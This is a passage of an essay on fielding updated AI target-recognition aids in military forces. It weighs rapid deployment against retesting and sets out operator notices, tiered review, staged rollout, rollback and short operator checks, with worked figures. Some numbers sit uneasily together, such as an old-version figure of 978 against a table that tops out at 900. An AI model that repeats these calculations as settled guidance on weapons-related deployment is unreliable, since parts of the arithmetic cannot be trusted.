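On 30 September, Hegseth told troops that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In a memorandum that day, he called for a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

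The objection is a strong one. If an enemy finds netting that hides its launchers from an AI aid, operators will keep missing launchers for as long as the retrained version is being tested. Delay led to the deaths at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the attack.

The worse the old version performs, the less time a force can spend preparing a notice before it installs the new one. Suppose a force has 1,000 contacts a day. If it installs version 2 immediately without a notice, its teams label 935 correctly each day. If it waits until it has prepared a notice that operators follow, they label 955 correctly each day from then on, but they use the old version until then. The table gives the longest wait that still produces more correct labels over the version's life than installing immediately.

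| Correct labels a day with the old version | Longest wait if developers replace versions after 30 days | Longest wait if they replace them after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | about 11 days | about 22 days |
| 800 | about 4 days | about 8 days |
| 700 | about 2 days | about 5 days |

If conditions have not changed, the old version still gives 978 and the force should not install version 2. These figures are calculated as if operators without a notice never relearn, which overstates the benefit of waiting, and as if all errors were equally serious. Even so, it seems from these results that a review lasting weeks is hard to justify when an enemy is adapting quickly, while a review lasting a day or two is usually worth the delay.

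A notice need not delay the software. Running two versions on 1,000 labelled pictures is quick, and a message can reach operators before an update does. At Dhahran, an instruction to restart every eight hours could have arrived days before the corrected software.

Kane and Chaudhry answer the objection by arguing that rushing a model into service can slow its adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has mapped its failures, and then bypass it. This is a prediction, although the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel in the spring did something similar.

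### Faster ways to retest

Forces could match the amount of testing to the size of the change, as the FAA does. The size of the code change is a poor guide, because a small retraining can move many errors. It would be safer to run the comparison on every update and let the results decide:

- If no labels change on the test pictures, the force installs the update and records the version.
- If labels change only where operators already check, or a new threshold moves errors in a known direction, operators also get a notice.
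- If new errors appear where operators accept labels unchecked, they get a notice and a short check.
- If the aid takes on a new task, the force runs an operational test with operators.

Developers will have reasons to prefer a lower tier, as Boeing did when it wanted to avoid simulator training, so someone else should assign the tier.

Releasing an update to a few units first limits the harm from errors that the test pictures missed. Suppose 20 operators each see 50 clear-view contacts a day and check one in 20 at random, which gives 50 checks a day. If the update has lowered accuracy from 99% to 93%, and the operators' checks are wrong 5% of the time, they would need about 140 checks, or three days, for the results to favour 93% over 99% by 20 to 1. The first units should work in conditions similar to those of the other units, and their reports to headquarters should include the version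 number during the trial.

Being able to return to the old version makes a fast release less risky, as long as the force decides in advance what would trigger the return. Returning works best in the first few days, before operators have adapted to the new version. After that, operators need notice of the return, as they would for any other update. Returning is a poor option if the developer retrained the aid because the enemy had learned to beat the old version.

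Short operator checks would address the gap that most of these rules leave. After an update, an operator could work through 20 recorded clear-view contacts, ten of which the new version mislabels. At half a minute per contact, the check would take ten minutes, or two hours a year with monthly updates. If passing required catching at least eight of the ten errors, an operator who checked every label would pass about 99% of the time, and one who checked only half of them would pass about 4% of the time.

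The exercise would also teach her, because in ten minutes she would see ten of the new version's errors with the right answers, much sooner than in ordinary work. Passing would show that she can follow the new rule during a test, but not that she will still follow it on a night shift two weeks later. Airport security services deal with this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags during normal work. A fake contact in a live video feed could end up in a real report, so armed forces would have to limit such hidden tests to training exercises.
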